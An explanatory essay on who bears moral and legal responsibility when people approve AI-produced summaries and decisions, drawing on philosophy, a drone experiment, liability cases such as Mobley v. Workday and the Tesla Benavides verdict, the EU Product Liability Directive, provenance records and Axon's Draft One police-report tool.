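To close it, Walton says, someone must exercise judgement at five points: what the system is for, what counts as a good output, how to check it, whether to act on it, and whether to stand behind the result. People can settle the purpose and the standards in advance, but the other three need judgement in each case. A doctor who uses AI to draft a patient's notes meets the requirement if she corrects the draft against her memory of the appointment before she signs it. The benefits officer had no such memory to check the summary against.

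The office does better than the recruiter's firm on the question of purpose, because legislators debated the income limit and set it openly. But the AI used payslips from January and February to decide what someone earned in March. That is a choice about what counts as current income, and perhaps nobody at the office or the developer noticed it was being made.

Walton insists that someone must have made the judgement. It isn't enough for the recruiter to be willing to defend the ranking. Nor is it enough for her to say that she has thought about it and trusts the system, because she would then have judged the system and not its criteria. This seems too demanding at first, since nearly everyone at work applies standards they didn't invent. Walton replies that a doctor joins a profession that has debated its standards and takes responsibility for them, whereas the firm just bought a tool that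 happened to contain a definition of merit. The distinction is sensible but hard to apply. A manager who spends ten minutes approving the developer's default settings has in some sense adopted them, and it is unclear how much thought would be enough.

Walton also claims that blame for these decisions runs "downhill" to the most junior and replaceable person. He bases this mainly on the invented recruiter. In the West Midlands case, both a staff member and the former chief constable are under investigation, so blame can reach senior people when outsiders are paying attention.

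### Is there really a gap?

Tigard (2021) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that technology doesn't create a responsibility gap, because the ways people hold each other responsible are flexible enough to cover it. As Walton summarises him, Königs (2022) argues in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* that those who worry about gaps haven't specified when they would arise and overstate the harm. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, answers that a responsibility gap nobody minds makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. That may be right about what the words mean, but it doesn't show that any gaps exist. Danaher (2022) argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some gaps are welcome, but he is concerned with tragic choices, and a refusal that overlooks a letter isn't one.

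Tigard is largely right about the benefits office. The officer can answer for the false sentence, the managers for the three minutes and the missing tests, and the developer for what it told the office about the product. Walton replies that someone can answer for a decision even if no one made the judgement behind it. That is also right, but people can be blamed for failing to judge, so someone is still responsible for the refusal.

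Another common reply is that an approver who signs without checking is negligent. That criticism is fair when an officer clicks after four seconds with three minutes available, or has noticed missing letters before and told nobody. It is much less fair when an officer spends all three minutes on each file as instructed, because the negligence then lies mainly with whoever decided that three minutes was enough.

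If several managers made that decision over several years, it may be easier to hold the office responsible as a group. Rubel and colleagues think this is plausible, because people do resent organisations and expect them to give reasons. They add that if a group's responsibility is only that of its members, those members have laundered their agency. One objection, from a paper summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, is that the people who develop an AI are connected only by their involvement with a machine, and that they join, leave and change roles. This is a good objection to treating the developer's engineers, the office's managers and the officer as one group, but a weak one to holding the office itself responsible, since the office has a budget, rules and a duty to applicants that continue when its staff leave. Matthias has since looked to organisations too, saying in a 2023 interview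 with The Irish Times that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

It is also hard to say who is responsible for many decisions made entirely by people. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in government, because so many officials contribute to what a government does. A human assistant could also have left the employer's letter out of a summary, and the officer might still have signed.

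But the assistant could have taken part of the blame. An AI can't, so that share falls on the officer, the office or nobody. That share is what remains of the responsibility gap once a person has approved the decision. It seems fairest to assign it to the office, which chose to replace the assistant and can find out much more easily than the officer how often the AI leaves things out.

### An approver who was persuaded

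Suppose instead that the officer opens the file in March and reads the employer's letter. The AI points out that the woman's contract entitles her to a month's notice pay, which would put her above the income limit. The officer checks the contract, thinks it over and agrees. Most careful officers would find the argument convincing, but the employer never paid her the money.

Several of the earlier claims fare differently in this case:

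| Claim | Officer who read only the summary | Officer who was persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had enough knowledge and control | Partly true | Mostly false, since the officer knew what the file contained and could have granted the claim |
| The officer is in a moral crumple zone | True if the officer takes most of the blame | Less plausible, since the officer had real control |
| The office launders its agency | True if it hides how little time officers have | Still possible if it hides that the AI argued for refusal |
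| Nobody judged the criteria | Probably true | False if the officer considered whether unpaid notice money should count |
| The approver was negligent | Depends on the time available | False, unless the officer should have asked whether she had been paid |
| The office is responsible as a group | True | True if it failed to check where the AI's arguments go wrong |
| Human decisions have the same defect | Largely true | True, since a colleague could have made the same argument |

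Walton says that people can take responsibility for standards they absorbed from elsewhere, provided they actually consider and adopt them, so the idea about notice pay can come from the AI. The persuaded officer is therefore answerable for the refusal without deserving much blame. Unlike the officer in the original case, who had no such reason to give, they can tell the woman, "I counted your notice pay," and she can reply that she never received it.

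The comparison with a persuasive colleague no longer holds when the AI uses the same argument in many cases. If it argues for refusing every applicant who has just lost a job, each officer may reasonably accept the argument once, while the office wrongly refuses dozens of people. No officer sees enough of these cases to notice the pattern. The better the AI's arguments are, the more responsibility moves from the approver to whoever can compare its conclusions with what later happened to the applicants.

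### How responsible people feel, and how others judge them

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI's support changes how responsible people feel. They had 274 participants watch videos from a self-flying delivery drone, which ran into trouble ten times. Each time, participants had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out actions as unsafe, leaving each participant with one, two, four or six. It always left the correct action available until the last round, when every action led to a crash. Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale.

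Those with only one available action felt significantly less responsible than everyone else. There was no significant difference between having two, four or six. Faas and colleagues report a statistic called *H*, which measures how far apart the groups are when all the answers are ranked from lowest to highest. Dividing it by the number of participants minus one gives the share of the variation in ranks that the number of options accounts for:

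| What participants rated | *H* | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Their own responsibility | 98.87 | 36% |
| Whether they caused the crash or could have prevented it | 58.58 | 21% |
| Whether they understood or could have foreseen it | 18.56 | 7% |
| The AI system's responsibility | 11.35 | 4% |

The paper is inconsistent about the last row. Its abstract says judgements of the AI didn't change, but its results report a significant difference between people with one option and people with six. Judgements of the AI's developer didn't differ significantly. Either way, people don't seem to have shifted most of the responsibility they stopped feeling onto the AI or its developer.

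Participants with one option could still reject it, but they did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions, or 3%. Being able to reject the option evidently didn't feel like much of a choice. The officer has two buttons, so the experiment suggests the officer would still feel responsible. Faas and colleagues worry that designers might exploit this feeling by adding pseudo-choices.

In the last round, nobody could have saved the drone, but people with several options felt more responsible for the crash than people with one. An officer's sense of guilt, or lack of it, is therefore poor evidence of how much control they had. The participants weren't trained drone operators and no real drone crashed, so professionals may feel differently about a real crash.

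Other people may judge the approver less harshly. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022) describes experiments about apparently biased decisions in courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare. Participants held the human decision-maker less responsible when an AI had contributed, even though they expected the AI to be less accurate. The reduction was about the same as when a human adviser had contributed. The summary gives no figures, so the size of the reduction is unclear.

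This result is compatible with Elish's account, because people can blame an operator less because a machine was involved and still blame them more than is fair. The result depends on people knowing that an AI was involved, and the woman who received the refusal letter doesn't know that.

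## Proving liability when a person approved the AI's advice

If the woman who lost her job in March wins her appeal, she gets the benefit, but nothing for the trouble she had paying rent while she waited. She might sue the office for negligence, but in England she would probably lose. In *Jones v Department of Employment* (1988), a man won his appeal over unemployment benefit, then sued because an official had carelessly refused it. The Court of Appeal held that the official owed him no duty of care, partly because he had a right of appeal. The woman could still seek compensation under data protection law if the refusal was an unlawful automated decision.

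Her negligence claim would fail before anyone asked what the AI had done, so an injured patient is a better example for the later steps. Suppose a hospital in Dublin uses an AI to summarise medical records and draft prescriptions. One patient's record contains a letter reporting a penicillin allergy. The AI leaves the allergy out of its summary and drafts a prescription for penicillin. A doctor approves the prescription, and the patient has a severe reaction.

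### What the patient must prove

| What the patient must show | How the doctor's approval gets in the way |
|---|---|
| Someone owed the patient a duty of care | Hardly at all for the doctor and the hospital, but the developer may say it relied on doctors to protect patients |
| That person or company was careless, or sold a defective product | The hospital can say that a doctor checked every prescription, and the developer can say that it told doctors to check |
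| The carelessness or defect caused the reaction | The developer can say that the doctor's decision caused it |
| The patient suffered a loss that the law compensates | It doesn't |

To decide whether someone was careless, US courts sometimes use a formula from the judge Learned Hand, and Irish judges weigh much the same things less formally. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if its burden, $B$, is less than the probability of harm, $P$, times the size of the loss, $L$:

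$$B < P \times L$$

Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, argues that the formula stops working when a hospital buys an AI because it sees patterns in scans that doctors can't. No amount of effort would let a doctor check such an output, so $B$ is practically infinite. A missing allergy is easier to deal with. Suppose the hospital issues 40,000 prescriptions a year, the AI omits a relevant allergy from 20 of them, and two of those patients have reactions that cost €50,000 each. The expected harm is €100,000 a year. If a doctor's time costs €60 an hour, the possible precautions compare like this:

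| Precaution | Yearly cost | Is it negligent to skip it? |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors read every record in full (20 minutes each) | €800,000 | No, it costs more than all the harm |
| The hospital regularly tests the AI's summaries | €20,000 | Yes, if testing would prevent more than 20% of the harm |
| Doctors open the allergy page (10 seconds each) | €6,667 | Yes, if looking would prevent more than about 7% |

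This patient's allergy appeared only in a letter, so the doctor could have opened the allergy page and still missed it. The patient therefore has a stronger claim against the hospital for not testing the summaries, but must also show that testing would have led the hospital to fix the problem in time.

### When a person's decision breaks the chain

Hart and Tony Honoré argue that a later act by someone else breaks the chain of causation if it is free, deliberate and informed. For example, a shop that sells a kitchen knife doesn't legally cause a stabbing. The doctor in Dublin acted freely but without knowing about the allergy. If the doctor had read the letter and prescribed penicillin anyway, the developer would have a much better defence.

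Even another person's deliberate act may not break the chain of causation if the defendant should have expected it. In 1970 the House of Lords held that the Home Office could be liable for damage that boys did to yachts after escaping its custody while their guards slept, because the boys were very likely to cause that kind of damage.

The law on defective goods has a closer parallel. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a woman said she had fallen ill after finding a decomposed snail in her ginger beer. The House of Lords held that a manufacturer owes consumers a duty of care if it sells goods with "no reasonable possibility of intermediate examination", as when the bottle is opaque. A developer could reply that a doctor's approval is such an examination. But in *Grant v Australian Knitting Mills* (1935), a man got dermatitis from chemicals in his woollen underwear. He could have washed the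 chemicals out, but the manufacturer still lost because nobody expected buyers to wash new underwear before wearing it. Similarly, a developer would struggle to argue that it expected doctors to read the records if it advertised its AI as a way to avoid reading them.

US drug companies can usually meet their duty to warn patients by adequately warning the doctor. An AI developer might argue that it did the same by telling doctors to check every summary. But a general warning doesn't help a doctor identify which 20 of 40,000 summaries omit an allergy.

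### The Benavides verdict and the "autonomous AI" defence

A court can also find that the person and the machine both caused the harm. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee's foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and Tesla argued that he alone was to blame.

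In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, with Tesla responsible for about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. In February 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict, which Tesla had said it would appeal. The plaintiffs' expert had recovered crash data from the car's computer that Tesla had said it couldn't find.

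McGee knew he wasn't watching the road, but the doctor in Dublin didn't know anything was missing. A jury might therefore assign the doctor a smaller share of the fault, though one jury's percentages don't bind another.

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and can argue that someone else was partly at fault. A developer can therefore still blame a doctor who approved the AI's advice. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that since October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

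### The cat's paw

US lawyers call it a "cat's paw" case when a biased employee gets an unbiased superior to punish someone. The name comes from a fable that goes back to Aesop, in which a monkey flatters a cat into pulling chestnuts out of a fire, then runs off with them, leaving the cat with burnt paws. The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011).

Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and an army reservist. His supervisor, Janice Mulally, resented his military duties and wanted to "get rid of him". She gave him a disciplinary warning for breaking a rule that, he says, didn't exist. Mulally's boss later reported that Staub had ignored the warning. Linda Buck, the head of human resources, had nothing against reservists. She relied on that report, looked through Staub's file and fired him. A jury awarded Staub $57,640, but an appeals court overturned the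 award because Buck had made some inquiries herself and hadn't relied entirely on the supervisors.

The Supreme Court reversed that ruling. It held that an employer is liable if a supervisor acts out of hostility to military service, intends the act to lead to a punishment such as dismissal, and the act is a close enough cause of that punishment to count in law. Buck's judgement was also a cause, but an injury can have several causes. Her judgement would have ruled out the supervisors' acts as a legal cause only if it had been independent of them and unforeseeable. An investigation doesn't automatically protect the employer either. If Buck relied on facts from the biased supervisors, the employer had in effect delegated the fact-finding to them. The employer escapes liability if it proves that it fired Staub for unrelated reasons.

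Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, agreed with the result but wanted to protect employers whose decision-maker investigates reasonably. He pointed out that a judge does not delegate the judgment to a witness by believing them. Even in his view, an official who rubber-stamps a recommendation has delegated the decision to whoever made the recommendation.

The Court's reasoning about causation carries over well to AI. An office that gives its officers three minutes and a summary has delegated the fact-finding to the AI, and can't call the officers' reliance on it unforeseeable. The trouble is intent. The Court held that it isn't enough for a biased report to lead foreseeably to a dismissal, because the supervisor must have intended the punishment. The doctrine therefore helps in some AI cases and not others:

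| Why the AI gives reservists low scores | Would the cat's paw doctrine help? |
|---|---|
| A hostile supervisor set it up to do so | Yes, because the supervisor intended the result and used the AI to reach it |
| It learned from a hostile supervisor's past decisions | Doubtful, because the supervisor never intended to harm these particular people |
| It picked up a pattern that nobody noticed | No, because nobody intended anything |

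In the last two cases, an employee would do better with a claim that doesn't require intent.

### Workday says it made no decisions

US law allows claims for "disparate impact", which means an employment practice disproportionately harms a protected group. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through software from the company Workday and got none. He sued Workday rather than the employers.

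In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let Mobley's disparate impact claims proceed (*Mobley v. Workday*, US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024). She reasoned that federal law defines an employer to include its agents, and that employers had allegedly delegated applicant screening to Workday. A company that sells spreadsheets isn't an agent when an employer uses one to filter out older applicants, because the spreadsheet doesn't take part in choosing whom to hire.

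Lin had asked Workday's lawyer about a vendor whose tool secretly rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college. The lawyer conceded that the employers would be liable for intentional discrimination only if they knew. Lin concluded that without liability for agents, apparently nobody would be liable. But she dismissed Mobley's own claims of intentional discrimination, because even if Workday knew about a discriminatory effect, that wouldn't prove it intended one.

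Mobley's evidence included a rejection that arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no person had considered his application. If the employer had held the AI's rejections until a recruiter clicked to approve them at nine that morning, he would not have had that evidence.

In May 2025 the court let Mobley invite other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that the court saw the AI screening as a single policy, although the tools' effects might vary between employers. The law firm DWT (2025) notes that courts look harder at such a group after the two sides exchange evidence. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Judge Lin also refused to dismiss claims under California law and a claim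 that the software uses signs of disability such as gaps in employment. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology looks only at qualifications.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says it "made none of the decisions" because recruiters at each employer chose whom to reject. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined, and that plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on the disputed features and nearly 500 that hadn't. That comparison is weak because people who join a lawsuit about rejections will report rejections from both kinds of employer. Lin will hear the arguments on 9 March 2027.

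### UnitedHealth and the promise of a doctor

Plaintiffs can also use a company's promise of human judgement against it. In November 2023 the families of two dead patients sued the US insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how long patients need care after leaving hospital. They say the company used its estimates to cut off care that doctors had recommended. UnitedHealth says the tool is only a guide and doesn't make coverage decisions.

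In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed the claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith, since the insurance documents had said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. For these claims, the families don't have to prove that the algorithm was defective, but they still have to show what losses the broken promise caused. The patients in the Cigna case make a similar argument.

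*Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct* (Zachary, 2026) reports that a judge ordered UnitedHealth in March 2026 to hand over documents about nH Predict, and that the plaintiffs allege more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. That figure may overstate the algorithm's error rate, though people often treat the two as the same. Only about 0.2% of patients appeal, according to the complaint, and those who did may have had unusually strong cases. The lawsuit was still going in late September 2026, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026), and nobody has yet proved the allegations at trial.

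### When only the effect on a group is clear

Civil courts normally require a claimant to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the loss. Suppose the AI in the benefits office wrongly caused 90 of its 310 refusals (29%), each costing the person refused £2,000, and nobody can tell which 90. Each of the 310 claims has a 29% chance of being right, so they all fail and the office pays nothing for £180,000 of harm. If the AI had wrongly caused 160 of the refusals (52%), all 310 claims would succeed, and the office would pay £620,000 for £320,000 of harm.

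Courts have handled similar problems in several ways. In *Hotson v East Berkshire* (1987), a hospital failed to diagnose a boy's hip injury, and proper treatment would have given him a 25% chance of avoiding permanent disability. The House of Lords gave him nothing for the lost chance, although some US states would compensate a patient for it. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), workers with a cancer caused by asbestos couldn't show which employer's asbestos had caused it. The Lords held that an employer was liable if it had materially increased the risk. In *Sindell v Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women couldn't identify which company had made the harmful drug their mothers had taken. California's supreme court let them sue the drug's makers, with each maker liable in proportion to its market share.

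*Teamsters v. United States* (1977) fits the benefits office better than *Fairchild* and *Sindell* do. The workers and the women in those cases knew that someone's wrongdoing had hurt them, whereas most of the 310 applicants might have been refused anyway. *Teamsters* was about a trucking company that kept Black and Hispanic workers out of its best driving jobs. The US Supreme Court held that once the government had proved a pattern of discrimination, the company had to show that it had turned down each applicant for lawful reasons. The same approach would make sense for AI, since the office can reopen its files much more easily than the applicants can, but *Teamsters* covers only discrimination.

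A claimant with evidence about her own case doesn't need the group's percentage. If the woman can show that the AI left out her employer's letter and that the rules required a grant for someone with no wage, her claim is far stronger than one based on the 29% alone.

### The EU's new product rules

The patient in Dublin will soon have a better claim against the developer. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 (corrected from 9 December in the original text). Older products stay under the 1985 rules. The new directive expressly counts software as a product, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The patient must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the developer was careless.

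If the patient shows that the claim is plausible, a court must order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and can require it in an understandable form. If the developer fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product is defective. The court also presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, as a reaction to penicillin is typical of an omitted allergy. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court may have to presume the defect, causation or both, but the patient must also show that whatever is to be presumed is likely. Htin's description of this last presumption omits that requirement. The developer can rebut all of these presumptions.

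Under the directive, a third party's act, such as approving the AI's advice, doesn't reduce the developer's liability to the injured person if a defect also caused the damage. Under that rule, Tesla would have owed the plaintiffs in the Benavides case the full $129 million in compensation, not a third of it, and could then have tried to recover McGee's share from him. A contract between developer and hospital can't limit the patient's claim either.

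The developer would probably argue instead that its product wasn't defective, because the instructions told doctors to check the record. The court must consider both those instructions and how people could foreseeably use the product. A developer that knows doctors spend three minutes on each prescription will find it hard to rely on instructions that take 20 minutes to follow. The developer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, unless national law removes that defence.

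The woman gains almost nothing from the directive. It provides compensation for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used professionally. It doesn't cover a missed benefit payment or discrimination. The directive also applies mainly to manufacturers, importers and sellers, so it wouldn't apply to the benefits office unless the office had built or substantially modified the AI.

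The European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help with claims that someone was at fault, including claims against deployers. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that the fault had led to the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal matters less for people harmed by approved decisions, because the proposal's preamble said there was no need to cover cases where an AI only gave advice and a person then acted on it. The reason given was that people could trace such harm to the human decision. That reasoning doesn't account for the missing letter, which nobody can trace by looking only at what the doctor decided.

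### Should liability move away from the approver?

Htin wants deployers and developers to bear more of the legal burden. A deployer would be negligent if it put a person in the loop without designing the work around what people can do, or without training that person to handle the AI's failures. If an AI caused harm that nobody could explain, the court would presume the developer was negligent unless the developer had followed a recognised standard for managing risk. Deployers and developers would both have to monitor the AI after release and report failures. The argument relies on legal scholar Guido Calabresi's principle that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. For example, one developer can fix a summary tool at a lower cost than thousands of doctors can check its output.

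The plan would suit the Dublin hospital, but parts of it need work. A developer could follow every step of a risk-management standard and still sell a tool that omits allergies, so a court should also ask for test results. Htin also suggests requiring judges to record their reasoning before they see an AI's score. But in the heart-sound trial, the doctors who judged first did no better overall, so a court that made this a legal duty could be requiring a safeguard that doesn't work.

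Under strict liability, a developer pays for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. Htin prefers negligence because strict liability might discourage innovation and open-source development. This is a fair concern for a small developer facing claims it couldn't have foreseen. It is less persuasive for a company that sells the same summary tool to hundreds of hospitals, because the company can measure how often the tool omits allergies and include the cost of the resulting harm in the price.

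The main objection to moving liability is that approvers will take less care if someone else pays. But employers in Ireland and England normally pay for their employees' negligence, and doctors and benefits officers there still have other reasons to be careful, such as keeping their jobs. The objection is stronger in the United States, where patients often sue doctors personally. Even there, doctors who fear being sued for rejecting the AI's advice may agree with it to protect themselves.

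The objection applies more clearly to the hospital. If the developer paid for every injury, the hospital could cut doctors' time from three minutes to one without paying for the extra mistakes. The developer should therefore be able to recover part of the compensation from a hospital that left its doctors too little time. The patient should be able to claim the full amount from either.

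## Keeping a record that shows what the AI contributed

The developer and the hospital in Dublin can only divide the compensation fairly if someone can establish what the AI left out and how long the doctor had to look for it. Facts like these cost very little to save at the time and may be impossible to recover later, so an organisation should decide what to record before anyone complains. The easiest way to decide is to start from what people will ask. About the refusal in March, an applicant, auditor or court would want to know:

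- What did the office give the AI, and what did it tell the AI to do?
- What did the AI produce?
- What did the officer see, and when?
- What did the officer think beforehand?
- What changed between the AI's version and the final one, and why?
- Who set the criteria?

An office that claims to "keep records" of its AI may mean very different things by it, and none of the usual kinds of record answers all six questions:

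| Kind of record | Example from the refusal | What it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of events | The AI produced a summary at 09:12 and the officer approved the letter at 10:05 | What happened, and when | What the summary contained |
| Version history | The AI's draft, every edit and the letter as sent | Who wrote which words | Why the officer kept or changed them |
| Statement of reasons | "Your income is above the limit" | How the office justifies the refusal | Whether those reasons produced the decision or came afterwards |
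| Disclosure label | "An AI system helped prepare this letter" | Whether an AI was involved | What the AI did |

### Designs for tracing a decision

Computer scientists call the history of a piece of data its provenance. Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2019), in *Decision Provenance*, extend the idea to decisions. They want systems to expose the inputs to a decision, the nature of the decision, and its effects further along. Their main reason is that data often passes through several organisations, each of which sees only its own part of the process. If the developer shortens the AI's summaries, the benefits office may notice only that they have become easier to read. If a housing office later turns the same woman down because her benefit claim failed, someone who reverses the benefit refusal needs to know about the housing refusal too.

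*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) draws on administrative law. Courts have long reviewed officials' decisions by examining the process and the papers, without knowing what the officials were thinking. The paper argues that explaining the AI model alone is too narrow for this kind of review, and that an organisation should keep suitable records at four stages: commissioning the system, building the model, making decisions and investigating them afterwards. The benefits office's most revealing document may be the business case from the commissioning stage, which assumed three minutes per file and was written long before the woman applied. A record that follows only the data would miss it, because no data flows from the business case into the refusal letter.

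For writing such a chain down, there is a common vocabulary called PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium, the body that sets web standards, published in 2013. It has three basic elements. An entity is a thing, such as a document. An activity is something that happens over a period of time and uses or generates entities. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software that bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. In these terms, the refusal looks like this:

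1. The developer (agent) writes the instructions for the AI (entity).
2. The AI (agent), acting for the office (agent), summarises the file (activity). It uses the instructions, the application form, two payslips, the bank statements and the employer's letter (entities).
3. This generates the summary (entity), which derives from the payslips.
4. The AI drafts a response (activity), using the summary, and generates a recommendation and a draft letter (entities).
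5. The officer (agent), also acting for the office, reviews the case (activity), using the summary, the recommendation and the draft.
6. The review generates the refusal letter (entity), which derives from the draft.

PROV has separate relations for using a document and deriving something from it. The AI used the employer's letter in step 2, but nothing in the later steps derives from it, so the omission appears as a dead end. Software could list every such dead end in the month's 1,000 files. Many would be harmless, like a second copy of a payslip, but an officer could check just the employers' letters on that list far faster than all the files.

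The file that the office actually keeps amounts to a single link, from the refusal letter to the officer.

However, PROV doesn't check whether the links it records are true. Step 3 depends on knowing what the summary derives from, and a language model's own account of which documents it relied on can be wrong. The office would need software that links each sentence of the summary to a document, and someone would have to check a sample of those links. Listing the AI as an agent in PROV also only records its involvement and doesn't settle whether anyone is to blame.

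### A sample record of the refusal

Suppose the office had changed its software so that officers saw the list of documents first, typed a quick view of the case, and only then saw the AI's work. A full record of the woman's refusal might read as follows:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | Application 412, decided 24 March |
| Legal criterion | Income limit, set by regulations |
| Working criterion | "Treat the last two payslips as current income." Source: the developer's default settings. Approved at the office by: nobody recorded |
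| Documents on file | D1 application form; D2 January payslip; D3 February payslip; D4 bank statements; D5 employer's letter, received 16 March |
| Documents given to the AI | D1 to D5 |
| AI system | Summary tool, version 4.2 |
| Instructions to the AI | Text 17 (stored in full elsewhere), written by the developer, last changed by the operations manager on 2 March |
| AI's output, 09:12 | Full text of the summary and draft letter; recommendation "refuse"; heading "Routine refusal, ready to approve" |
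| Documents the summary draws on | D2 and D3 |
| Selection and order | Risk score 0.21, below the 0.80 needed for close reading; 31st in the queue, after 30 refusals |
| Approver | Officer 7, trained on version 4.1 |
| Opened before seeing the AI's output | D3, for 50 seconds |
| Officer's first view, 10:03:20 | "Probably refuse. February wage is over the limit, but does she still work there?" 60% sure |
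| Shown to the officer, 10:03:25 | Summary, recommendation, draft and heading; buttons for "grant" and "refuse" |
| Opened afterwards | Nothing |
| Decision, 10:05:10 | Refuse, 90% sure |
| Changes to the draft | None |
| Reason, in the officer's words | "Wage over limit." Deciding document: D3 |
| Sent to the applicant | Refusal letter, with a note that an AI summarised her file, recommended refusal and drafted the letter |
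| Later events | 20 April: applicant appeals, citing D5 |
| Delete after | Six years, unless a complaint or claim is open |

The software can fill in most of this by itself. The officer types only the first view, the reason and two percentages.

An investigator could learn a lot from this record in five minutes. The employer's letter had arrived eight days earlier, and the AI received it but left it out of the summary. The officer wondered whether the woman still had her job, which the letter would have answered. Then they read the AI's summary, opened nothing else, and became much surer of their decision. The weight-of-advice measure can't detect this influence because the officer was already leaning towards refusal. The influence appears only in the officer's greater confidence and in the fact that they stopped asking about the woman's job.

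The record doesn't prove that the AI caused the refusal, since it can't show what the officer would have done without the AI. The first view wasn't entirely free of the AI's influence, since the AI had already left the file unflagged and placed it after 30 refusals. Having a payslip open on the screen for 50 seconds doesn't prove that anyone read it.

First views can embarrass the people who write them. An officer who was right at first and then followed a wrong recommendation has left evidence of their own mistake, and colleagues who hear about it may start typing "not sure" on every file. The office could reduce this risk by keeping first views out of performance reviews. First views are mainly useful as evidence, since judging first didn't improve overall accuracy in the heart-sound trial.

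### Who wrote the police report?

Axon, the largest supplier of body-worn cameras to US police, sells Draft One, which turns the audio from an officer's camera into a draft police report. The officer fills the gaps, corrects the mistakes and signs it. In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, published an investigation based on public records and Axon's manuals. It found that Draft One saved neither the first draft nor any later version. Once an officer had pasted the text into the department's records system and closed the window, the only record of who had written what was the officer's memory. If a report mentioned a "threatening gesture", nobody reading it could tell whether the officer had added it or the AI had assumed it.

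An Axon product manager told a roundtable that the company didn't store the AI's draft "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for its customers and prosecutors. Another Axon executive suggested that officers who use a word processor don't have to save every draft either. EFF replied that a word-processed report has one author, whereas a Draft One report combines the work of two. That is a good answer for the AI's draft, but the word processor comparison is fairer for the officer's own edits, since few writers would want every sentence they deleted kept for years.

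Axon also maintained that Draft One was transparent. In a written response to an inquiry, it pointed to a blog post on the subject, and its product page advertises a history of each use "without storing the draft itself". By default, Draft One won't write reports about felonies or arrests. The log does show when a blocked officer changes the incident type and tries again, which a version history would miss. But without the draft, the log can't show where the gesture came from.

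Even a label can make AI-assisted reports easier to find. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required one on every such report, so it could search for the words "draft one" and find more than 3,000 reports from about four months. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to list theirs.

Axon's *Edit Analysis for Draft One* (2025), dated two weeks before EFF's investigation came out, describes how the company uses a language model to compare drafts with finished reports, remove personal details and summarise what officers changed, so that the company can improve the product. Agencies can opt out of this analysis, but they had no copy of the draft themselves.

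Axon has since changed the product. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes an option, planned for release in December 2025, to keep the AI's original draft. The option is off unless an administrator turns it on, and it saves only the unedited draft, not the versions between it and the final report. Administrators can also produce a report of Draft One use across all their officers, which EFF had found no way to do.

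Saving the original draft would still leave a less obvious gap. Officers can type or dictate extra details for the AI to include, and Axon doesn't store those notes, although the log shows whether there were any. A defence lawyer who finds the threatening gesture in the original draft therefore can't tell whether the officer added it or the AI invented it, even if the video shows whether the gesture happened.

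A changed draft also doesn't prove that the officer thought about it. Agencies can require officers to alter between 10% and 40% of the words, but moving words around counts as a change. They can also have the software insert absurd sentences, including one about highly trained squirrels, which officers must delete before they submit the draft. Officers can find and delete these sentences without checking any facts about the incident.

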